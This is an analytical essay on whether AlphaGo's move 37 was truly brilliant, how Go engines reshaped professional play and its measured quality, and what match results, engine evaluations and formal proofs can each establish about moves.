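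The reporter at the hotel wrote that AlphaGo's eventual win proved the move's value, although one win is weak evidence about any single move. A speaker in the documentary went further, saying that the game "kind of turned on its axis" at move 37.

Simpson took the idea from the film, the only source he names for the episode. He grants that some observers thought the game was still balanced long afterwards, but concludes that the move was decisive in AlphaGo's victory. He then uses it to define "unpredictable brilliance", meaning AI advice that experts would reject but that turns out to be right. He argues that military commanders will have to decide whether to trust such advice over their own judgment. As Simpson notes, that problem never arose in Seoul, because Huang placed whatever stone the program chose, so nobody had to accept the move before seeing how the game went.

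In 2026, DeepMind's Hassabis made a still stronger claim, writing that move 37 "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He called this incredible foresight.

The stone may well have been useful a hundred moves later. But both players chose those later moves with the stone already on the board, and AlphaGo could steer towards positions in which it helped. Almost any reasonable stone would look well placed by the end of a game its player won. To show that move 37 was decisive, one would need evidence that AlphaGo would have done worse with a different move.

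### What stronger engines make of it

Later engines allow a rough comparison of that kind. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review made with KataGo, reports that KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has since said that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of roughly 25% before any search. He adds that the evaluation of the position hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options that were about equally good. Wu is an expert amateur, not a professional, but he bases these points on KataGo's analysis rather than on his own playing strength.

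A flat evaluation would not by itself show that the move was ordinary. An accurate evaluation already assumes the best move will be played, so it should stay the same when a player finds that move, however hard it was to find. A move is special when the alternatives are worse. Wu's more important point is therefore that AlphaGo had other moves about as good, so it would probably have stood about as well without the shoulder hit.

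The same analysis is strong evidence that the move was not a bad one, because playing the move did not lower Black's evaluation. The professional rule against fifth-line shoulder hits was wrong for this position, at least by the estimate of an engine much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016.

The 25% and the one in 10,000 measure different things, because AlphaGo's network was trained to imitate people and KataGo's learned from self-play. KataGo's network immediately proposes a move that AlphaGo's hardly considered. Wu infers that the move does not depend on deep calculation. The possible continuations are fairly simple, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. He doubts that anyone could explain this properly in words, and would probably expect any neat explanation to leave out most of what makes the move work. Fan Hui's network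 of stones may describe the position fairly, but a player could not use it to tell whether the next shoulder hit is good.

Move 37 might have helped decide the game by taking up Lee's time and shaking his confidence, even though the evaluation hardly changed. Lee used between a tenth and an eighth of his two hours on a single reply, and Yoo blamed Lee's loss on mistakes in overtime. But Lee might have run short of time anyway, and putting an opponent under pressure would be a different achievement from the foresight that Hassabis described.

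### Lee's move 78

Three days later Lee played a move that people praised at first and doubted later. He had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when, as White, he wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 and resigned after move 180. Go professionals called Lee's move "God's Touch", and Redmond said after the game that it was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win.

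Some professionals already had doubts. On the day of the game, a participant in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread that apetresc started in 2016, wrote that Gu Li had reportedly called the move divine, but that two professionals on another broadcast could not make it work if Black answered correctly. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, recalls that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the brilliant move "didn't actually work". KataGo's analysis supports this view. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the engine would have responded calmly and kept a comfortable lead.

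AlphaGo failed to punish Lee's move because its own evaluation was wrong. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reproduces Hassabis's explanation that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87. Maddison said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a one-in-10,000 chance of being played, the same figure as for move 37. The search overcame the policy network's low estimate for move 37, but AlphaGo had probably searched Lee's move very little.

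DeepMind knew before the match that this could happen. In the film, a member of the team says AlphaGo judged most positions extremely well but some kinds of position very poorly, and in those it could rate a dead group of stones as alive. Wu says modern engines still have a milder form of this weakness. They are far better than people at weighing many plausible moves in a quiet position, such as the one at move 37, but less reliable in sharp fights that require precise calculation, such as the one at move 78. Professionals sometimes still out-calculate them in such fights.

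Engines can also make the same mistakes. In 2018 an amateur replayed the fourth game with Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine built on DeepMind's published methods. Its search never included Lee's wedge, even after millions of simulated lines, and once the stone was on the board it gave the same wrong reply as AlphaGo. Another amateur pointed out the right reply, a threat to capture the wedging stone from below, and thought a strong amateur could find it with some time. When Leela Zero played both sides from that reply, Black still won. Leela Zero's agreement with AlphaGo was therefore no evidence that AlphaGo's reply was correct. KataGo handles that fight, so its support for move 37 is stronger evidence than Leela Zero's would have been.

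Lee's choice still made sense. He was losing, so a sound move would probably have led to a slow defeat, and his best chance was to make the position difficult. The wedge won the game against AlphaGo, although it would have failed against a perfect opponent.

### "Called a mistake, then proved brilliant"

The familiar summary fits the fourth game badly and the second only partly. It is fair to say that experts rejected move 37, since Fan Hui did, Gu Li may have, and few professionals would have played it. But Redmond, whom people quote most often, was surprised and undecided.

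AlphaGo's win could not show that move 37 was good, any more than its loss three days later showed that Lee's wedge was sound. The best evidence for move 37 is KataGo's analysis, which came years after most people had accepted the move. That analysis supports calling the move sound and very hard for a human in 2016 to consider. The engines' analysis counts against calling it brilliant, if "brilliant" means that it won a game that other moves would not have won.

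By the last day of the match, move 37 had made some observers more cautious about criticizing AlphaGo. In the fifth game, AlphaGo played a move that Redmond said looked like a mistake, similar to the one that had lost it the fourth. Google's report, written after AlphaGo had won, described a move that looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". In 1997, outside analysts had been similarly unsure about a bad rook move that Deep Blue played because of a bug.

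## What professional Go players changed after AlphaGo, and whether they improved

During the Lee Sedol match, many experts would say only that AlphaGo's odd-looking moves might turn out to be good. Within two years, professionals were playing such moves themselves. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but in February 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his engine Leela with AlphaGo's published methods. Players could now analyze any position with a program at least as strong as the best human players.

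### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

Many games of Go begin with a stone on the star point, where the fourth lines from two edges cross. This stone doesn't secure the corner, because the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally nearer the corner, and build a small group that the defender cannot capture. Players had always known this, but teachers told their pupils to wait before invading. The invader gets a little territory while the defender gets a wall facing the rest of the board, and the wall is worth most when the board is still empty.

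Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo played a series of online games against leading professionals and sometimes invaded at 3-3 almost at once. Suppose Black has a stone on the star point in the lower right corner. The simplest version goes like this:

1. White plays on the 3-3 point.
2. Black cannot kill the invader, so Black chooses a side to close off. Black plays just to the right of the star-point stone, directly above White's, and White can no longer move up the right side.
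3. White goes the other way, playing just to the left of the first white stone, directly beneath the star-point stone.
4. Black blocks again, on the third line, immediately to the left of White's new stone.
5. White bends underneath that block on the second line, and Black extends one step further left to keep White in.

In the old joseki, White next played a stone on the second line of the right side, next to Black's first blocking stone. Black blocked it, White connected it to the corner, and Black repaired the weak point this left in the wall. White had gained a few points and it was White's turn again, so the exchange seemed to have no drawback.

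The engines left out those four moves and played elsewhere. Players explain that the exchange made Black's wall solid. Without it, the wall keeps weak points that White may be able to exploit later, so the influence Black got in return for the corner is worth less than the old teaching assumed. On that view, the invasion is good even on an empty board.

The same habit spread to other sequences. In August 2026, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*. Morse said the main lesson from the engines was that, at any point in any pattern, the rest of the board may make it right to stop and play elsewhere. He said people had expected instead to copy the engines' new patterns. A player who starts several standard sequences and stops each early can lead an opponent into replies that are normal in each corner but bad in combination.

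### The joseki that disappeared

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how much corner play changed. They collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. They then calculated the share of each year's games in which each pattern appeared.

The five most popular patterns of the years before Leela quickly fell out of use. The most popular one afterwards had hardly ever appeared before 2017, and its share rose to 18.7%. For about fifteen years the four most common patterns had together made up between 8% and 13% of the total, and after Leela's release they reached 37%. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists apply to market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares,

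$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

so that if $n$ patterns were all equally common, $H$ would be $1/n$. The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. It is as if professionals had gone from choosing among 200 equally popular patterns to choosing among 20.

The best players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of corner play by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because engines don't explain their moves, so it takes great skill to understand a recommendation and play on from it. The best players may also have studied with engines more.

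This study has no comparison group, since no professionals were kept away from engines. But the old shares had been so steady, and the break so sudden, that it is hard to see what else could have caused it. Reports from inside the profession support this explanation. 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a South Korean newspaper article from March 2026, describes the old joseki as practically discarded. It adds that a long-established study group of professionals has lost its purpose because players now study with engines. An official of the Korean Go association told the paper that fights in the centre have become more common, because players follow an engine's sequence as far as they can and the fighting starts where they leave it.

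Top professionals' approach to the opening may have changed again by 2026. Morse says they now rely less on long memorized sequences than they did before the engines, and more on general principles, though he admits he doesn't know well how they study.

### Two attempts to measure improvement

New moves need not be better moves. In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to find out whether professionals were making better decisions. (The first author is the researcher Minkyu Shin, not the Go champion Shin Jin-seo.) They took more than 5.8 million decisions from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every decision, KataGo picked its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. This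 took about 10,000 simulated positions per decision, or 58 billion altogether. The score for a decision was

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

where each $w$ is a winning chance in percent. If KataGo's move gave the player 52% and the move actually played gave 49%, the decision scored 97.

The researchers then estimated each year's effect on quality, controlling for who was playing so that changes in the mix of players could not by themselves produce a trend. To their surprise, quality stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–17.

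A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced an opening sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. As the database grew, new sequences came later in games, so the score drifted down for decades. It jumped after the engines arrived.

The paper's title credits the improvement to novelty, but its figures support this only modestly. Before the engines, the novel move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves at the same stage. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, leaving novel moves about 0.09 points behind. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, so its extra gain of 0.51 adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves, compared with a general gain of 0.60. Novelty could still matter indirectly, if leaving a known path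 early leads to positions that players handle better. Shin and colleagues say that the causal chain remains to be established.

The researchers tested in several ways whether players had merely memorized engine moves. About 40% of decisions matched KataGo's first choice, and when the researchers removed these, the remaining decisions still improved after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. It rose, too, for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games an engine had played against itself, dated as if from just before the engines' arrival. If players had only been repeating engine sequences, their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

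These tests are good evidence that players were not reciting whole openings, but weaker evidence that they were not relying on memorized corner patterns (joseki). A player can use a memorized joseki in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before, and the move would still count as unmemorized. Many corners followed the same few patterns after 2017, so some of the gain probably came from memorized joseki.

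In the second study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Choi, Kim and colleagues compared professional play before and after the release of Leela, which first gave players access to an engine. They analysed 750,990 moves from 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019. They used another engine, Leela Zero, to calculate how much winning chance players gave up per move, on average, over the first 30 moves of a game. Before the release, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30%.

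Serious errors, which the researchers defined as moves that lost ten points or more, fell by 0.15 to 0.50 per game. The worst mistake in a game shrank by four to seven points. Players under 28 improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points more than older ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers assigned players to age groups at random, as expected if age mattered.

Professional standards might have been rising anyway, so Choi and colleagues also compared countries. AlphaGo played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and interest was much lower in Japan, which scored 5 on Google's index of searches for "AlphaGo", compared with 100 for China and 97 for South Korea. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese professionals had access to engines too, so this comparison probably understates the effect. A later version of the study, *How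 Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), reports that players' moves came to match the engine's suggestions more often and that less skilled professionals gained more.

### When the teacher marks the exam

Both studies are weak in the same way because they used engines to grade professionals who had learned from engines. Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, the program Choi and colleagues used as their standard. A player who copied its moves would have scored better whether or not the moves were good. The comparison with Japan doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers graded players from all three countries with the same engine.

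Engines beat every human, so their ratings of moves aren't arbitrary. But an engine's move may be best only for a player who can follow it up as the engine would. Engines also share errors, as when Leela Zero and AlphaGo both gave the wrong reply to Lee's wedge.

Results between professionals cannot settle whether the whole profession has improved. Expected scores under Elo depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so if everyone became stronger by the same amount, nobody's expected score would change. But results can help test whether the engine's measure of move quality is related to winning. Choi and colleagues report that players whose moves improved by that measure were more likely to win their games, which is some evidence that it tracks more than resemblance to the engine.

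TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with engines, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data in the 2023 paper suggest engines have had a minimal effect on human performance. But even a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up, since a player makes 15 of the first 30 moves. At Choi and colleagues' figure of 0.756 points per move, the total is about 11 percentage points of winning chance in the opening alone. That would be a large gain if an engine's percentages applied to games between people.

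### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A match in Seoul in July 2026 gave some indication of whether professionals had improved. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said before the match that nobody could currently beat an engine in an even game. He therefore took a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones on the board before White's first move, and White received only half a point of komi. These terms gave him a lead of about 18 points.

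Broadcasters' engines gave Shin Jin-seo a 99% chance of winning at the start of the games, but he lost the first, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo had opened with an unusual approach to a corner. Morse says that Shin took it for a move designed to exploit a weaker opponent and played too defensively. When Shin later tried to make up for this in the centre, he lost the fight.

In the second game KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin Jin-seo chose a complicated reply that led into a sequence professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". Within about five minutes the players had made 53 moves and settled roughly a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that a single deviation in such a sequence can badly damage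 a player's position, but Shin made no error. This left less of the board on which he could make mistakes. He later cut a large white group in two, fought KataGo in the centre and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided fighting, concentrated on territory and won by 11.5.

His win suggests that professionals learned more from ten years with engines than how to play moves the engines rate highly, because the final score of a game comes from the rules and not from KataGo's evaluation. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, himself a top professional, as saying that without those years of learning, winning even with a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. This is an expert's estimate, and there is no earlier result to compare it with, because nobody gave Lee Sedol two stones against KataGo in 2016.

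Three games are also very few. Morse says that FineArt, a strong Chinese engine, beats professionals about nine times in ten at the same handicap in quick online games, though somewhat less often against the very best. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or about once in 36 matches. With a 30% chance per game, the same calculation gives 22%. The result suggests that Shin Jin-seo does better than professionals usually do against FineArt, but it is compatible with his losing most such games. He made a similar point himself, saying he still couldn't claim with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo at two stones.

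The match conditions also helped him. According to Morse, the organizers turned off KataGo's handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, and did not let it think during his turns. He had also spent months studying KataGo. He knew the long corner sequence in the second game from the engines' own analysis, so it partly showed that KataGo's answers work against KataGo. That is useful evidence that he had learned them correctly, but the fight in the centre of the same game is better evidence of his strength in unfamiliar positions.

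Shin Jin-seo started his third game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he gave up seven points, slightly less than the usual komi. This doesn't show that he could play Black against KataGo without handicap stones and keep the game close if White received no komi. Morse raises that idea but doesn't believe it. Shin was deliberately giving up points to simplify the position, and a player without a large lead can't safely do that.

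The 99% is a forecast for two players of the engine's own strength, for whom an 18-point lead is almost always enough. Human professionals with the same lead against FineArt usually lose. So the gain of 11 percentage points in winning chance in the opening, which follows from Choi and colleagues' figures, would not raise a professional's win rate against other professionals by that much. The true benefit is probably a good deal smaller. The moves probably did get better, but the studies' percentages overstate the improvement.

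*알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reported from a conference in September that Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the strongest player, as that between heaven and earth. His remark suggests that the strongest player, at least, is stronger than his predecessors. But Lee may have been modest, and a gap between two players doesn't show that engines caused it.

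### Copying from an answer key

Lee doesn't think the change has been good for Go. He said he had learned Go as an art, "but if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." The quote is from Michelle Kim's February 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review on how engines had changed professional play, as reproduced in *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer chess forum.

Fanatical Futurist (2026), which reprinted text from the feature, describes professionals who train to reproduce engine moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know why the moves are good. One player Michelle Kim interviewed said the engine seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension". This is deference in the sense used earlier, and professionals have a good practical reason for it, since good moves win games whether or not the player can explain them.

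The usual evidence that players copy engines is how often their moves match the engine's first choice. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives Shin Jin-seo's rate as over 37%. The blog Live in the Future puts it at 37.5%, against an average of 28.5% for professionals, and attributes the figures to Korea's professional league. Shin's higher rate is believable, but a match doesn't show that he copied the engine. Some moves are obvious to any professional, and a player who found the best move unaided would also match the engine. The narrowing of corner play that Choi and colleagues found in 2025 is stronger evidence of imitation, because thousands of players had studied those corners for centuries without settling on the same few patterns.

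Others think engines have made the game more accessible. According to the same feature, they have made training more equal, and more women are climbing the rankings as a result. Before 2017, a player who wanted an expert opinion on a move had to find a strong player willing to give one. Morse says he would probably have had to go to Asia for that, and that he can now test a theory against KataGo at home. Choi Jeong, the most prominent woman in recent professional Go, reached the final of the Samsung Cup, a major international tournament, in 2022 and lost to Shin Jin-seo. She had already been the leading woman player for years, so her success is not clear evidence that engines helped. The finding that less skilled professionals gained more fits the argument about access better, although it isn't about women in particular.

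Teachers worry that pupils will accept an engine's answers without understanding them. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about thirty young players in Seoul, told 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that children who get used to an engine's quick answers may stop thinking for themselves. He wants them to understand why the engine chooses a move instead of memorizing it. Morse has noticed that weaker players are now far too confident in a move if KataGo agrees with it. He says that before engines, a beginner reviewing a lost game would guess at a better move and try it next time.

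At an event for the AlphaGo anniversary, Shin Jin-seo said he now wants to play Go he can explain. He doesn't always accept the engine's recommendation. Morse recalls that in commentaries on his world championship games, Shin would sometimes name the move KataGo recommended, say he believed it was one of the engine's errors, and give the move he thought correct.

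## What a game result, an engine score and a proof each establish

Shin Jin-seo may well be right that some of KataGo's recommendations are errors, even though he needs a two-stone handicap to beat it. Finding out would take an independent check, one that does not rely on the judgment being tested. KataGo's own evaluation can't be that check, because Shin is disputing it.

Chess and Go offer three kinds of independent check. The rules determine the result of a game, regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves, but results mostly measure how well a player plays overall. An engine score, which is another program's evaluation before and after a move, bears directly on that move, but it is an estimate, so people need some reason to trust the engine. A proof covers every possible reply, as an endgame tablebase does, and settles its question for good, but people have proofs for very few positions.

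### What a match result shows

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Suppose the two had been equally strong, so that each game was a coin toss. Five games can then go in $2^5 = 32$ equally likely ways. AlphaGo wins all five games in one of these and exactly four in five of them, so the chance of 4–1 or better for AlphaGo is

$$\frac{1+5}{32} = 0.19$$

or about one match in five. Statisticians usually want a chance below 5% before they reject the assumption of equal strength. The match could not even rule out that AlphaGo was somewhat weaker. A player who wins each game with probability 34% still scores 4–1 or better about once in twenty matches, and by the Elo formula such a player is about 110 points below the opponent. Anyone who concluded from the Seoul match alone that engines had overtaken the best humans was right, but on modest evidence.

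Much stronger evidence came within ten months. Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo played 60 games online anonymously and won them all. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch 2017) lists Park Junghwan, then the top Korean player, among the losers. Against equally strong opponents, the chance of winning 60 games out of 60 is $2^{-60}$, less than one in a quintillion. To have even a 5% chance of such a run, a player needs a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 rating points.

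Those were fast games, so they measured how well people play Go with little time to think. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo* records that the program then beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, 3–0 in a formal match. A player would beat an equal opponent three times in a row one time in eight, so this result adds little by itself, but it shows no sign that the program lost its lead at a slower pace.

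The most lopsided result was between two programs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The same calculation puts the gap at 600 points or more. DeepMind (2017) published ratings of about 3,700 for the version that played Lee, 4,800 for the one that won the online games, and over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. Inferring from the 100–0 result that AlphaGo Zero would also beat Lee easily requires an assumption built into the Elo scale, that a player who beats a stronger opponent will beat a weaker one too.

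### How many games it takes to test one move

Suppose a move raises a player's winning chance from 50% to 52%. That is a large gain for a single move between strong players. To detect it from results, one could have two evenly matched players start from the same position many times, half the time after the new move and half the time after the old one. The number of games needed on each side of the comparison is about

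$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.52$. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. The answer is about 9,800 games with the new move and as many with the old one.

The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so an effect half as large needs four times as many games. Choi and colleagues found an average gain of 0.756 percentage points for professionals, and confirming a single gain of that size would take about 69,000 games on each side.

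Professionals will never play one position often enough for the results to show what a move is worth. Engines can, but their games show only what the move is worth to engines. Game results therefore test players well but individual moves poorly. A game between two players adds up the small differences between all their decisions. The Stockfish developers' 60,000 test games could settle which evaluation was better because the evaluation influenced every move of every game. Nobody has run such a test for move 37, and running one on Lee's move 78 with AlphaGo as the opponent would have given a misleading result.

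### Ranking world champions with a weaker engine

People therefore use engine scores to judge single moves. They trust the scores because they infer from the engine's wins that its evaluations must be good on average. In 2006, chess players disputed how far that reasoning extends, and whether it even requires an engine stronger than the players whose moves it evaluates.

The computer scientists Guid and Bratko, in *Computers choose*, ranked the world chess champions by the quality of their moves in title matches. They used Crafty, a program rated about 2620, to search about six moves ahead for each side in more than 37,000 positions. For each position, they took the difference between Crafty's evaluation of its own preferred move and its evaluation of the champion's, then averaged these differences for each player. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, came first.

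Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that this method measures resemblance to Crafty, so the best player is by definition Crafty itself at the same depth of search. He argued that the ranking of the strongest programs might come out roughly upside down, since a program much better than Crafty will disagree with it more often. Riis, a computer scientist and former tournament player, gave examples. Crafty marked down a rook sacrifice by Bobby Fischer against Bent Larsen by 0.41 pawns, when in Riis's view only that move led to a clear win. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a bishop move that Riis calls crushing, but Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns and did not have it among its first 20 choices.

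Guid and Bratko replied with a calculation. Let a player find the best move with probability $p$ and the computer with probability $p_c$, and let there be $n$ inferior moves in each position, all equally tempting. The computer approves of the player's move if both find the best one, or if both choose the same inferior one:

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

Their example has three players, who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a computer that finds it 70% of the time. Each position also has ten inferior moves. The computer's choices would match 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the players' moves. These figures are much lower than the rates at which the players find the best move, but they rank the players correctly, and the weakest player gets no advantage from being about as good as the computer.

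The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the player's mistakes and the computer's are independent. Riis objected that they might not be. Suppose that in every 100 positions the computer is wrong in 30, and the weakest player makes the identical mistake in 15 of those. His other 15 mistakes come in positions where the computer is right. The two then agree on 55 best moves and 15 shared mistakes, so he gets credit for 70 and ranks above the player who finds the best move 90 times but gets credit for 63. A computer weaker than the players can rank them correctly if none of them tends to make the same mistakes it does.

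Later work tested whether the ranking depended on Crafty. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, by Guid and Bratko, describes the results of a 2008 study by Guid, Perez and Bratko and a 2011 study that used three stronger programs. Different programs' scores for the same position varied a great deal. For one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching to the same depth gave scores from 0.20 pawns in White's favor to 0.35 in Black's. Yet every program, at every depth, ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion. Crafty ranked these three in the same order even when it searched only two half-moves deep, one by each side.

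The choice of engine affected the order of players who were closer together. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov, while Rybka 3, then one of the strongest programs, reversed their order. Fischer also did significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. These changes are in the direction Riis's objection predicts, since he took his examples of misjudged moves from Kasparov and Fischer. Guid and Bratko accept that an engine's style may affect the ranking, though only to a limited extent. They also warn that Capablanca's score reflects his preference for simple positions, where errors are easier to avoid.

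Agreement among the four engines doesn't prove them right, since all of them relied on hand-written evaluation and may have shared mistakes. Peter Ballard, a reader, suggested a better test in a letter printed beneath Riis's article. He noted that Capablanca lost a long title match to Alexander Alekhine in 1927, and asked how often the loser of a match had the better score for quality of play. Answering that would check the engine's scores against results, as Choi and colleagues did for professional Go players.

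Riis also raised an objection that using a stronger engine would not resolve. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the better move is the one more likely to provoke a mistake, which depends on the opponent. Kasparov took his opponents' weaknesses into account, and an evaluation that ignores the opponent does not count this in his favor.

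Crafty was good enough to distinguish Capablanca's play from Steinitz's, but useless for evaluating Kasparov's bishop move. Its errors on particular moves could average out over thousands of positions, which doesn't help when evaluating a single move.

### Testing engines against exact answers

According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, Jean-Marc Alliot later repeated the exercise on 26,000 champions' games with Stockfish on a supercomputer, assuming that the engine's moves were almost perfect. The same assumption proved wrong for programs that play Awari, an African board game. Researchers have since solved the game completely, so every position has a known result. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that the solution showed the two top Awari programs, which people had thought nearly perfect, played a correct move only 82% and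 87% of the time.

Husna and Müller did the same kind of test in Go. Go has no endgame tablebases, because stones stay on the board and the number of possible positions does not shrink as it does in chess. But late in a game, stones that nobody can capture may divide what is left into separate small regions. Müller's solver uses this in three steps:

1. It finds the safe stones and territory, and so the regions still in dispute.
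2. It analyses every line of play within each region separately, which is far less work than searching the whole board.
3. It compares how much each available move would improve its region. If one move is at least as good as all the others by this measure, that move is optimal. If some moves can't be ranked against one another, the solver searches those candidates to the end of the game.

The test positions came from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In *Analyzing KataGo*, the thesis behind the published paper, Husna (2024) recounts that Berlekamp demonstrated the theory by setting up a plausible endgame, beating a Japanese champion from it, then swapping sides and beating him again.

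The book has 22 problems in which White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in an average of 12.8 of them without search, and 16.2 with a search of 100 visits (simulated lines of play). It chose a winning move in 98% of 126 positions from games that the solver had played out from such problems. These positions were easier, often with four or more winning moves, while the original problems had one or two.

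The researchers also had KataGo play White against the solver from 120 of the positions, all of which White could win with correct play. The solver won all 120 when it played White, and KataGo won 109, or 90.8%. Husna's thesis says KataGo searched 100 visits a move, while the paper says 500. KataGo tended to go wrong when the board had several long corridors of similar value, and it often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less.

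More search did not reliably help. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In problem C.3, only one move wins, and KataGo never chose it, even with 200,000 visits. Haque and colleagues, who present the same experiment, report that KataGo estimated White's winning chances in C.3 at 30% to 34%, when the correct figure is 100%.

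Composers design such problems to be hard, so KataGo's error rate on them is weak evidence of its error rate in ordinary endgames. But KataGo made these mistakes in positions far simpler than a middle game, and nothing in its output marked them as mistakes. Without the solver, a player could not have known that the 30% for C.3 was one of them.

### What a proof leaves open

Proofs can correct experts as well as engines. In a life-and-death problem in Go, the question is whether a group of stones can escape capture. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection by the champion Cho Chikun. They work out which part of the board matters for the group's survival, and can then ignore enemy moves anywhere else because those moves cannot change the outcome.

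In one problem, Cho's book calls the first move difficult and gives a single correct answer. The solver proved that another first move also saves the group, so the book was wrong that its answer was the only one. The proof establishes this without any evaluation by a stronger player or engine.

In a second case that looks similar, the book made no mistake. The solver found a move that Cho's book lists as a failure. The group does live after that move, but with less territory than after the book's answer. A Go player wants to live and keep as much territory as possible, but the solver's proof covered only survival. A proof is final only for the question the program was given, so proving that a move lets the group live does not establish that it is the best move.

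Go's most famous hard problem, number 120 in the 1713 Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, shows how much of the game still can't be proved. The task is to find the best result when Black plays first on a board full of interlocking fights. Players have written whole books about it, and their best line, which they considered tentative, had Black winning by three points. Engines could barely analyze the problem, because its strange shapes rarely arise in the games they learn from.

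In 2019 Jane Street, the trading firm where David Wu developed KataGo, published his account of training the program on this problem. For a week, about 70% of its self-play games started from positions in the problem. Many of these positions came from human solutions, but the program had no information about which moves people thought best. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics humans had found, including one very odd-looking move that emerged only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves in the main line, after which White would win by one or two points.

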